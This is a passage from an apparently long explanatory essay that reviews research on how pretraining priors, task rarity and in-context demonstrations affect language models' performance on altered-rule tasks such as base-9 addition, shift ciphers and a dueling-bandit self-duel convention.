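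In the programming task, the choice of test problems affects how large the gap in performance looks. GPT-4's first attempt was right 68% of the time when it wrote programs for a version of Python that counts from 1, and 87% of the time in ordinary Python. But many ordinary Python programs also work when counting starts at 1. On the problems where they don't, GPT-4 scored 41% in the modified version and 83% in ordinary Python.

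### What demonstrations changed

Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 worked examples of addition in each base, with the steps written out:

| Demonstrations | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 79.7% | 99.9% | 68.4% | 70.6% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

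They conclude that demonstrations narrow the gap but don't close it, and that more demonstrations probably wouldn't either, since the gains had begun to level off. This holds for bases 9, 11 and 16, but in base 8 the gap disappeared, and one demonstration was nearly enough. GPT-4 evidently could already add in base 8, and the demonstrations only elicited that ability. In base 9, where accuracy rose more slowly, they may also have taught it part of the method.

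A single demonstration made things worse in bases 11 and 16. Wu and colleagues suspect that this has to do with the letters these bases use as extra digits.

### Newer models

These scores are out of date, since the GPT-4 version dates from March 2023. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the changed-base sums again in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, with newer models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 scored 82.7 out of 100 for the final result and Gemini scored 65.4. These are F1 scores, which penalise both wrong and missing items, so they aren't comparable with the accuracies above. Yang and colleagues also told the models which condition had changed and how the parts of each problem depended on one another, and they give no base-10 score, so their results can't show whether the gap has closed.

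In most of the eleven datasets, which also include code and images, the models were good at identifying the changed condition but worse at working out what followed from it. GPT-4 had shown much the same pattern, passing the comprehension checks but failing the tasks.

No one appears to have published a like-for-like repeat of the 2023 experiment on current frontier models. The atomic chess results show that models from 2026 can still have trouble with an altered rule, but not how today's models would do on base-9 sums, which may now be easy for them.

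### Habits from post-training

A stubborn default may also come from post-training. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure such habits. Its instructions require the reverse of conventions that annotators follow when they write example answers for supervised fine-tuning, such as adding comments to code or setting out advice as a list. The test has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. Language models grade the answers, and after some tuning their grades matched those of human experts 98% of the time.

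One question asks for three sentences with one, two and three typos. Another gives ten easy questions and tells the model to get exactly five right. A third contains a trap but no unusual instruction. It asks how many televisions two workshops assemble in 20 days if one assembles 36 a day and the other 40. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so a good reply points out the mistake.

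On the English questions, overall scores ranged from 75.7% for OpenAI's o3 to 30.4% for a small Qwen3 model from Alibaba. Skill at ordinary instructions was no guarantee of a high score. The larger Qwen3 model without extended reasoning came fifth on IFEval, an older test of conventional instructions, and fifteenth on this one. A version of the same size that reasons before answering did better overall, though not on every type:

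| English questions | Qwen3-235B Instruct | Qwen3-235B Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 40.3% | 54.2% |
| Unconventional formatting | 21.7% | 57.9% |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 21.9% | 58.4% |
| Deliberate flaws in the text | 35.7% | 56.6% |
| Code without comments | 85.4% | 79.7% |
| Noticing a faulty question | 34.8% | 5.9% |

Zhang and colleagues think that reasoning helps a model reconsider habits from fine-tuning. The Thinking model in the last row is a large exception. It almost never noticed a faulty question, and the same was true in Chinese, where it scored 17.0% against 45.2%. Training on problems with a checkable answer may have strengthened its habit of always choosing an answer, although the test doesn't establish this.

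Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to supervised fine-tuning, but every model they compared had already been through post-training, so some of the habits could come from pretraining. Books and websites seldom contain deliberate typos or deliberately wrong answers, so a base model might also resist instructions to produce them. A preference for bullet points seems more likely to come from annotators. One test is to give the same text to a base model and to the assistant built from it. A habit that appears in both probably comes from pretraining, while one that appears only in the assistant comes from post-training.

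### What kind of belief the agents had

The self-duel transcripts in the experiment by Xia and colleagues suggest two different sources. Three of the four printed answers are based on the concept or purpose of a duel, and therefore on the meaning of a word. The fourth refers to the "traditional" problem and makes a false claim about a research topic.

The models may have learned the false claim from real papers. A dueling bandit algorithm has to compare different arms until it has found the best one, so text about these algorithms probably focuses on such comparisons. Or the models may have learned little more than the name of the problem and inferred the rest from the word "duel". The wrong claim that an arm would always beat itself makes this second explanation more likely.

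Ignorance alone explains the four answers less well, because they all lean the same way, although Xia and colleagues chose which answers to print. Post-training could still explain the pattern, because GPT-4 Turbo and o1-preview are both post-trained assistants from OpenAI and no one asked a base model the same question.

The question also came too late to measure a prior under the behavioural definition, because the models had already read the system prompt and its conflicting hints about self-duels. A cleaner test would ask the question first with no system prompt, then with only the sentence that allows self-duels. If the model answered no both times, it would have a prior that the rule did not override. If it answered no only after reading the full prompt, the prompt's wording would be the more likely cause.

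The case also differs from base 9, where GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension check and then got the sum wrong. "Can an arm duel against itself?" is in effect a comprehension check for the self-duel rule, and the models failed it in the printed answers. At least in those conversations, they hadn't accepted the rule, so they aren't examples of a model that understands a rule but fails to apply it.

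Premise 1 is therefore reasonably well supported as a description of what the models said, but the source of the assumption affects premise 2, that the rarity of the task is to blame. Text that uses "duel" in its everyday sense is common, but there may be little text in which one contestant takes both sides, and such text could have taught the models that the technical use of the word is different.

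## What makes a task rare or out of distribution

According to Premise 2, the agents made a wrong assumption because dueling bandits are rare in pretraining data. Xia and colleagues presumed this rarity, and wrote that the models' misunderstanding makes the problem out of distribution. This is nearly circular, because if the only evidence that a task is out of distribution is that models get it wrong, being out of distribution can't explain why they get it wrong. The premise needs a definition of "out of distribution" that doesn't depend on the failure, and researchers use the term in at least four ways.

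### Four meanings of the term

An input can be rare even when the task is common. Multiplying two numbers is a common task, but some numbers appear in text far more often than others. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests the same grammatical points with rarer words. On one type of passive sentence, models answering yes-or-no questions were right 91.4% of the time with common words and 76.2% with the rarest. On a construction with "there", their accuracy fell from 88.5% to 76.1%. A second method, based on the probabilities a model gives to the sentences, showed a small rise on that construction, from 86.0% to 88.6%, so a lower score with rare words doesn't always mean that a model has lost the grammar.

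A task can also be a new instance of a familiar kind, as most altered-rule tasks are. A particular sum in base 9 may never appear in a model's pretraining data, but the data contains a lot of addition and some explanations of number bases.

An unsupported task is further from the pretraining distribution than a rare one. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes pretraining text as a mixture of tasks, where each task t has a prior probability π(t). A task is unsupported if π(t) = 0. A model that used Bayes' rule to choose among its pretraining tasks could never choose an unsupported task, because a prior of zero stays zero whatever the evidence.

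The fourth possibility is an unsupported instruction. Let p(i | t) be the probability that pretraining text expresses task t with the instruction i. The instruction is unsupported for that task if p(i | t) = 0, however common its words are elsewhere. Tong and colleagues give the example of a speaker of Indian English who writes "please revert with the numbers", meaning "please reply". If "revert" appeared mostly in programming text during pretraining, the model will interpret it as "undo". The model can write a reply, but it has not learned to connect "revert" with that task. An agent with access to the user's files might undo yesterday's changes instead of answering the email.

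An unsupported task and an unsupported instruction call for different remedies. If only the instruction is unsupported, the prompt just has to identify the task. Rewording the instruction, for example as "please reply with the numbers", may be enough. Tong and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, consistent demonstrations can also identify the task even when the instruction is unusual. If the task is unsupported, rewording can't help a model that only selects among tasks it learned in pretraining.

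### Seen too seldom to be learned

A probability of exactly zero is a strict requirement. Indian English is common on the web, so a large model has probably seen "revert" used for "reply". Tong and colleagues therefore call an instruction "effectively unsupported" if the probability is above zero but too small for the model to reliably learn the connection from a finite amount of text.

The same thing can happen to a whole task. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* by inserting invented tasks into the pretraining text of OLMo, a family of open models, and training versions with 4 million to 4 billion weights. In one task, the model saw two tokens from a set of 100 and had to predict a label that depended on how they compared in an order the researchers had chosen. Another task used modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The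 researchers put half of each task's 10,000 examples into training and used the other half to test whether a model had learned the rule or only memorised examples.

The researchers varied the frequency from about a thousand examples in every batch of training text to one example in every ten batches. Larger models learned the rarer tasks much better than smaller ones. Models also learned less when the same number of examples arrived in bunches with longer gaps between them. Huang and colleagues explain this by competition within the network: in a small model, updates from ordinary text overwrite what it has learned about the rare task before the next examples arrive, while a larger model has enough capacity to keep it.

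No single frequency therefore separates rare tasks from common ones. The same training text can be enough to teach a task to a large model but too little for a small one. This casts doubt on premise 2, because a small research literature might be enough for a model as large as GPT-4 Turbo. But the experiment only tested models of up to 4 billion weights, on artificial tasks of three tokens each, so we can't infer from it how many papers on dueling bandits would be enough.

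### Common and rare versions of the same operation

To test whether a task's frequency affects a trained model, one has to compare tasks that differ in frequency but not in difficulty. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Embers of Autoregression* with pairs of simple operations. One operation was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". Decoding works the same way for every shift, and the prompt stated the shift and included an example.

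GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used. With a shift of 2, it decoded 2%. The only other shift on which it scored above 3% was 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers. These were also the three most common shifts in C4, a large public collection of web text. The other pairs showed similar differences:

| Operation | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
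|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin, which adds "-ay" to words | 39% | The same rules with "-uv" | 13% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | 9/5 × x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 × x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

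Some of the rare versions may also be harder. People find reverse alphabetical order more difficult than alphabetical order, although that may be due to lack of practice. But GPT-4's results on sorting numbers indicate that reversing an order is not much of a problem in itself. C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

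McCoy and colleagues also varied how likely the correct answer was as a piece of text. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages encoded with a shift of 13 when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was a jumble of words. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words was 97% when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was an unlikely one.

Logically, the likelihood of the sentence shouldn't matter, since each coded message has only one correct answer. The researchers explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

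P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

A perfect decoder would give every wrong output a P(input | output) of zero, but a language model's estimate can be above zero. Suppose this estimate is 20 times higher for the right sentence than for a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 100 times more common. The model then gives the wrong sentence five times the probability of the right one. When decoding one message with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

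McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks are harder for language models than common ones, and they explicitly don't claim that models are incapable of rare tasks. They mostly used plain prompts that didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, and they expected such reasoning to raise the scores. Their results therefore support the link between frequency and error in premise 2, but not the word "cannot" in premise 3.

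### Frequent numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) studied rare inputs in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, because its pretraining data, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public. They counted how often each number in an arithmetic question appeared in the Pile, then compared the model's accuracy on the most frequent and least frequent tenths of the numbers.

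With two demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-J answered 35.9% of the multiplication questions correctly, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for numbers that were frequent in its pretraining data than for infrequent ones. On addition questions, it scored 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. Increasing the number of demonstrations to sixteen hardly changed either gap. The infrequent numbers still appeared millions of times in the data, so frequency can affect accuracy even for things a model has seen many times.

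Some of the gap may be due to difficulty, since frequent numbers are often small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 83. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the difference of more than 20 points between GPT-J's accuracy on 23 and on 24. The counts also include every use of a number, such as in dates and prices, so they measure familiarity with the number more than practice at multiplying it.

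The gap almost disappeared in one task, converting decades to years. After eight demonstrations, GPT-J did this almost perfectly for both frequent and infrequent numbers. The conversion only requires adding a zero, and a model that has learned this rule can apply it to numbers it has rarely seen.

### What happened to these effects

All these scores come from older models. GPT-J dates from 2021, and the GPT-4 version that McCoy and colleagues tested dates from June 2023. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the experiment with o1-preview, which was also one of the two best agents in the dueling bandit experiment.

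With o1-preview, the large gaps between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For instance, it formed 100% of first-letter acronyms and 99.9% of second-letter acronyms correctly. But differences are hard to see when scores are this close to 100%, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview was clearly better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also decoded ciphers with a shift of 13 better than those with a shift of 12 when the answer was an unlikely sentence, but about equally well when the answer was a likely one.

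The model also wrote a longer chain of thought for some rare tasks. It used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although it got nearly all of both right. For three of the five pairs, it used almost the same number of tokens for both tasks. The effect of likely answers was more persistent. Across the shift cipher tests, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

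Later evidence is patchier. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports an earlier finding by Prabhakar and colleagues that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, also decoded the common shifts well and did worse on others. The paper's own method, which writes better instructions for a task, improved accuracy most on the less common shifts. Simple letter exercises have become easy for models that reason. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. That test didn't compare common and rare versions, but it suggests that researchers now need harder tasks to detect any effect of frequency.

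*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on harder tasks. The models had to solve 80 problems in obscure programming languages, with each language's documentation in the prompt. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. The table shows the best result in each language across all models and prompting methods, alongside the number of projects tagged with that language on GitHub, a code-sharing website.

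| Language | GitHub projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The drop from Python is enormous, but it can't all be due to rarity, because the inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose. A Whitespace program, for example, consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Among the five obscure languages, the rarer ones don't consistently have lower scores. Befunge-98 has fewer projects than Brainfuck or Whitespace but the best result. The lowest scores differ by only one or two problems, so their order isn't very meaningful. The test does show that models from 2026 can still fail badly at an unfamiliar task even when its rules are in the prompt.

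### Borrowing from a common relative

Rarity alone explains why a model would do badly, but not why it would make one particular mistake. To explain that, premise 2 needs the further claim that when a task is rare, the model takes its default assumptions from a more common task that resembles it. The dueling bandit agents would then have applied the rule from ordinary duels that the two parties must be different.

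*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) puts a similar idea into mathematical form. It deals with choices between two candidate entities or actions, which it calls keys. The prior for a key k and a task t is

π(k, t) = π(k) × π(t | k)

where both probabilities come from counts in the pretraining text. A "shortcut" key is a wrong candidate whose pairing with a task is more frequent than the right one, so that frequency favours it even though the prompt favours the right answer. In the dueling bandit problem, picking two different arms would be the shortcut. The formula makes the claim precise, but it doesn't show that this is what happened.

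A model that borrows a rule from a more common task should give the answer that would be correct under that rule. The errors that McCoy and colleagues print are mixed evidence of this. When GPT-4 had to use "-yay" at the end of words beginning with a vowel, it wrote "inay" and "ofay", as in a more common version of Pig Latin. But it may instead have continued the pattern of the other words in the sentence, which all correctly end in "-ay". In the reverse sorting task, it put "evergreen", "exalted" and "flagrant" in alphabetical order in the middle of a list that was otherwise mostly reversed.

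Other errors seem to come from a lack of practice with the rare rule, because the model wasn't following the common one either. Asked to apply 7/5 × x + 31 to 328, GPT-4 answered 457.6. The correct answer is 490.2, and the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula would have given 622.4. Asked for the second letters of seven words, it wrote PLEEGET. The correct answer is PARTIES, and the first letters would have given AMPSFMA.

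A proper test would count such errors across a whole dataset and check whether the common rule's answer appears more often than other wrong answers. A stronger test would use the method of Huang and colleagues to insert two invented tasks with similar wording but different rules into the pretraining text, keeping the frequency of one constant while making the other more common. If borrowing occurs, models should apply the common rule to the rare task more often as the common task's frequency rises. A rare task with no similar common task should lead to scattered errors instead.

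Borrowing from a common language can also help a model with a rare one if the rules carry over, but is harmful otherwise. Sharma and Chopra cite a study of Pyth, a rare language derived from Python, in which demonstrations raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. In Sharma and Chopra's own languages, which don't resemble Python, three demonstrations added only 0.8 points on average.

### How to measure rarity

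Developers of closed models such as GPT-4 Turbo don't publish their pretraining data, so outsiders can't count how often a task appears in it. Even with the data, counting would be difficult because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the same task can take many forms in text. For example, a search for "ascending order" will miss most lists in ascending order.

Some researchers therefore count how often a task appears in a public collection such as C4 or the Pile, and assume that the closed model's data is similar. This assumption is imperfect. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that its training data may contain a different mix of documents. Sharma and Chopra's study uses GitHub counts in the same way. It is safer to test an open model and count in its own pretraining data, as Razeghi and colleagues did,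 though open models are often weaker.

Another substitute is the probability that a language model assigns to a text. This is easy to obtain from an open model and works for any sentence, but it depends on what the model has learned as well as what was in the data. Using it to explain the model's behavior can therefore make the argument circular again.

Researchers can invent a task, as McCoy and colleagues did with the "-uv" version of Pig Latin. The name and exact rule are then certain to be new, but the underlying operation is often familiar. Inserting the task into pretraining, as Huang and colleagues did, gives researchers full control over its frequency but requires training a model from scratch.

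### Where dueling bandits belong

Dueling bandits are very unlikely to be an unsupported task. Xia and colleagues cite papers on the subject from 2009, 2011 and 2012, long before GPT-4 Turbo was trained. The models' remarks about the "traditional" problem also suggest that the subject was in their training data, though it was probably rare.

The rarity of the whole problem also cannot explain why the agents failed at only one part of it. GPT-4 Turbo did well at finding the best arm, which is part of the same problem. The models got one convention wrong, that an arm may duel itself.

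That convention looks much more like the case of "revert". The word "duel" and the action of giving the same answer in two places are both common, but pretraining text may seldom connect them. If so, a model would have almost no support from pretraining for reading "duel" as an instruction to pick one arm twice. One could check this by searching an open collection of pretraining text for passages on dueling bandits, counting how many mention an arm that duels itself, and testing a model trained on that collection, though no one appears to have done so.

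The self-duel may also be rare as an output. Most text would continue "the duel is between Arm 5 and" with a different arm, which could push a model towards naming two different arms even if it had understood the convention. In the cipher tests, o1-preview was still sensitive to how likely the answer was. The experiment could test this explanation by having the model choose from a numbered list of all 15 possible pairs of the five arms, including self-duels. The right answer would then be an ordinary number instead of a repeated arm.

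Premise 2 is therefore plausible only as the narrower claim that the models had seldom seen the word "duel" used for comparing an option with itself. This weakens the step to premise 3, because a limit on learning unsupported tasks in context would not apply to a task the model largely knows, where the difficulty is one unfamiliar use of a word.

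## How much evidence it takes to override a prior

If "duel" rarely refers to comparing an option with itself in a model's training data, the model will give that reading a low but nonzero probability. Evidence in the prompt can raise that probability, and enough of it makes the unusual reading more likely than the usual one. Overriding a prior is therefore a matter of degree, and the amount of evidence needed can be estimated.

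### Adding up the evidence

In 2022, Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is an implicit form of Bayesian inference. On this account a model has learned many tasks in pretraining, the prompt is evidence about which of them produced the text, and the model's predictions improve as probability concentrates on the right one. Tong and colleagues extend the account to prompts that contain an instruction. Call the intended task t* and a rival task t. On a logarithmic scale, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

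log odds of t* over t = log [π(t*) / π(t)] + log [p(i | t*) / p(i | t)] + log [p(x | t*) / p(x | t)] + Σₙ log [p(xₙ, yₙ | t*) / p(xₙ, yₙ | t)]

The first term is the prior. The second is the evidence from the instruction i, and the third is the evidence from the question x, as when the digit 8 in a sum rules out base 8. The last term adds up the evidence from each demonstration. If the total is above zero, the intended task is the more probable of the two. With natural logarithms, the total is measured in nats, each of which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

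As an example with invented numbers, suppose the prior odds are 10,000 to 1 against the intended task, a deficit of 9.2 nats. Each demonstration is about 1.65 times as probable under the intended task as under the rival, so it adds 0.5 nats of evidence. Eighteen demonstrations add only 9 nats, so it takes 19 to pass even odds. An instruction that adds 5 nats isn't enough on its own, but it reduces the number of demonstrations needed to 9.

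| Demonstrations | Probability of the intended task, no instruction | With an instruction worth 5 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 15% |
| 9 | 0.9% | 57% |
| 15 | 15% | 96% |
| 19 | 57% | 99.5% |
| 28 | 99.2% | 99.99% |

The instruction alone makes the intended task almost 150 times as probable, but someone who saw only the model's answers would probably notice no difference. At temperature 0, the answers would not change at all until the intended task became more likely than not. An instruction may therefore supply half the evidence needed to override the prior without changing any answers.

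Even odds are also a low standard for an agent. In the easier of the two dueling bandit set-ups, an agent might know that Arm 5 is best but choose the self-duel 57% of the time and otherwise pair Arm 5 with Arm 3. It would then add about 183 strong regret over 2,000 rounds, compared with less than 4 if it chose the self-duel 99.2% of the time. So when Xia and colleagues wrote that instructions could not "fully" override the bias, they may have been describing an agent that was past even odds but still adding a lot of regret.

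How strongly a demonstration supports one hypothesis depends on how likely it would be under the competing one. The sum 34 + 21 = 55 is correct in both base 9 and base 10, so it gives no evidence for either. The sum 75 + 48 = 134 is correct in base 9 and could appear in base 10 only as a mistake. If one base-10 sum in a thousand contained that particular mistake, the demonstration would provide 6.9 nats of evidence for base 9, and two like it would overcome prior odds of 10,000 to 1 in favor of base 10.

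A Bayesian reasoner would therefore have identified base 9 long before the last of the 16 worked examples that Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4, so most of the model's remaining errors were probably in calculation.

Tong and colleagues illustrate the same point with cities. A prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris fits both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so it does little to help a model choose between Washington and New York for the USA. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out capitals. They also tested models on naming the sport associated with a country. Qwen3-235B was right 60.2% of the time when given eight demonstrations that named distinctive national sports, but only 20.2% of the time when the eight were compatible with several rules. A smaller Qwen3 model scored 55.9% and 16.4%.

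### Flipped labels

An early way to test whether demonstrations could override a prior was to give them the wrong labels. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) used ordinary classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. They put 16 demonstrations of each label into the prompt and swapped the labels on a growing share of them, until every positive review was marked "negative" and every negative one "positive". They did not tell the model about the swap. They scored the answers by the usual labels, so when every label was swapped, a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would score close to 0%, and one that guessed would score 50%.

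The experiment covered five families of models from 2020 to 2022. The average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 across the tasks fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% when all the labels were swapped. Reversing every answer would have given about 10%, so the model behaved roughly as if it had reversed five in six. Small models' accuracy hardly changed, and that of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing.

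The larger models' priors were easier to override, which is surprising because we would expect a larger model to have learned the usual meaning of "positive" more firmly. In terms of the sum above, each demonstration must have added enough extra evidence in the larger models to outweigh any increase in the prior.

A second test supports this. When Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning in these tasks, models had to learn what each label meant from the demonstrations. Small models lost far more accuracy than large ones, and larger models gained more from additional demonstrations.

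The researchers then compared Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after further training on tasks phrased as instructions. Flan-PaLM did better when the labels were "foo" and "bar", beating PaLM by 9.6 percentage points at the smallest size. But when every label was swapped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no version of Flan-PaLM fell below chance. This training had apparently strengthened the model's ability to learn from demonstrations, but had strengthened its reliance on the usual meanings of words even more.

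Post-training may have had a similar effect on the dueling bandit agents, in which case part of their resistance came from after pretraining. This is uncertain because Flan-PaLM is an old model, and its additional training used tasks with conventional labels, which differs a good deal from the reinforcement learning used to train a reasoning model.

The log-odds account also helps explain an apparent contradiction. Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that random labels in the demonstrations hardly lower a model's accuracy, which many readers took as a sign that models ignore the labels. But in a task with two labels, half of the random labels are right and half are wrong. The evidence for the usual rule and for the reversed rule cancels out, leaving the prior to determine the answer, so a model that attends closely to the labels could score the same as one that ignores them.

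### Pictures that contradict expectations

More recent evidence comes from vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Shown a picture of a peacock edited to have three legs and asked how many legs it has, such a model often answers two. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, asked whether the models can't see the third leg or can see it and answer from habit. (This is not the 2024 paper by another Wang on which Xia and colleagues rely.)

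They built a test from 1,160 pictures and five kinds of question: the number of an animal's legs, its colour, the shape of a traffic sign, the direction an object faces, and the position of one object relative to another. The usual answer was correct for 650 pictures. The other 510 had been edited to make it wrong, for example by showing a red tiger or a diamond-shaped stop sign. Two people checked each picture without knowing the intended answer. The demonstrations were other pictures labelled with their correct answers, balanced as evenly as possible across those answers so that a model couldn't improve just by learning which one was common.

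With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 percentage points on the edited pictures and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on the edited pictures and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. If the demonstrations had only taught the answer format, scores should have risen on both kinds of picture. Models with about 30 billion parameters from four other families also improved overall, by 11.5 to 30.3 points.

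The direction of these results is more certain than their size because the paper's figures are sometimes inconsistent. For the 32-billion-parameter model and animals in the wrong colour, the paper reports a gain of 15.3 points in one place but accuracies of 70.0% and 96.7% in another, a gain of 26.7 points.

Several control experiments used the leg-counting question and the 32-billion-weight model:

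| What the researchers changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no demonstrations) | 32.1% |
| 16 demonstrations of counting legs | 54.4% |
| 16 demonstrations of counting plain shapes | 43.5% |
| 16 demonstrations of naming animals' colours | 34.6% |
| 16 demonstrations of naming the shapes of signs | 25.2% |
| 16 leg-counting demonstrations with blank images | 28.4% |
| No demonstrations, parts of the image that identify the animal hidden | 46.3% |
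| No demonstrations, the same number of other parts hidden | 28.2% |

Demonstrations of counting raised the score even when the objects were plain shapes, while blank images and sign shapes lowered it, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the improvement. The second-to-last row is the most direct evidence that a prior was responsible. Wang and colleagues identified which pieces of the picture the network had internally encoded as, for example, "peacock", and blocked them while it wrote its answer. Accuracy rose by 14 points without demonstrations. Recognising the animal had evidently kept the network from reporting all the legs it could count.

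In a further test, with slightly different settings, they added a sentence before the question stating the usual number of legs, such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs." The sentence is true but irrelevant to the picture. Adding it lowered accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9% without demonstrations and from 53.7% to 51.0% with 16 demonstrations. This is roughly what the log-odds account predicts if the sentence adds a small fixed amount to the log-odds of the wrong answer, which demonstrations can outweigh.

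Shuffled answers had a different effect here from the random labels in Min and colleagues' test. On simple drawings with no misleading prior, 32 demonstrations with shuffled answers left the smallest Qwen3-VL at 63%, but reduced the largest from 81.1% to 57.5%. Because these questions have six or more possible answers, shuffled answers support a third hypothesis, that the answer is unrelated to the picture, instead of supporting two rules equally. The large model seems to have given that hypothesis some weight.

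Demonstrations helped much less where the model lacked the skill itself. The gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. The researchers also asked models to count between 8 and 16 plain shapes in a drawing, where there was no prior to overcome. The models were bad at counting that high, and a few demonstrations didn't fix this. They helped with some numbers but made results worse for others, including 10 and 15.

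### One odd instruction, or a different one each time

The experiments so far used either demonstrations alone or a sentence that was easy to understand. The dueling bandit prompt may have contained an unsupported instruction, which uses a word in a sense the model never learned in pretraining. Tong and colleagues prove two theorems about how far demonstrations can make up for such an instruction.

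The first, Theorem 3.2, covers supported instructions. It requires that the model has learned the intended task, that the demonstrations are independent examples of it, and that they distinguish it on average from every rival. For a large enough number of demonstrations N, it then limits the error in the probability that the model gives to an answer:

error ≤ β e^(−αN) + ε

The rate α depends on the rival task that is hardest to tell from the intended one. The factor β contains whatever doesn't grow with N, such as the prior and the instruction. A strong prior therefore makes β large but doesn't change α, and doubling the odds against the intended task requires only a fixed number of additional demonstrations (between one and two in the example above). The term ε is the difference between the actual model and a perfect Bayesian one, and it doesn't necessarily shrink as N grows.

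To allow for unlucky samples, the theorem sets α at half the average evidence per demonstration. In the invented example, the first term of the bound falls below 1% only after 56 demonstrations, compared with 28 for the simple sum. The theorem also doesn't specify how large N must be before the bound applies. It describes how quickly demonstrations override a prior, but it isn't a method for choosing the length of a prompt.

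Under the same assumptions, copying one instruction into every demonstration adds no evidence, because the prompt's writer chose the wording only once. Each independent paraphrase does add evidence. The emphatic commands and exclamation marks that Xia and colleagues tried may have made no difference because they repeated a rule already in the prompt. But the theorem assumes that repeated copies count only once, and whether a particular network treats them that way has to be tested.

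Theorem 3.3 deals with an unsupported instruction, for which p(i | t*) is zero and so its logarithm is minus infinity. Taken literally, this means no number of demonstrations could make up for it. But a real network turns any text into finite numbers and produces some answer.

Tong and colleagues therefore start from a familiar instruction for the same task, such as "reply", and track the model's score along a straight line from the numbers that represent it to those that represent the unusual instruction, "revert". The score at the end of the line replaces minus infinity. They prove that this score is finite for a standard network design. It depends only on the instruction, so it stays the same however many demonstrations follow. Each demonstration adds evidence, which eventually outweighs the score at the same exponential rate as before.

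The result is different if each demonstration comes with its own odd instruction. Every new example then adds evidence for the task and a new cost as well, and the total rises only if the evidence is larger. The table continues the invented example, with prior odds of 10,000 to 1 and 0.5 nats per demonstration:

| Instruction | Demonstrations needed to pass even odds |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| One clear instruction, worth 5 nats | 9 |
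| One misleading instruction, costing 5 nats | 29 |
| A different odd instruction in each demonstration, costing 0.3 nats each | 47 |
| A different odd instruction in each demonstration, costing 0.6 nats each | No number is enough |

Prompts with typos in a few demonstrations fall in between. The intended task still prevails if the combined penalty from the typos grows more slowly than the evidence for that task.

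The finite score is the weak point because, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, pretraining data can't determine what a model does with an instruction it never saw paired with the task. The theorem describes an ideal reasoner that extrapolates in a particular way, and a separate error term accounts for the difference between that reasoner and the actual model. If that term is large, the theorem guarantees little about the actual model.

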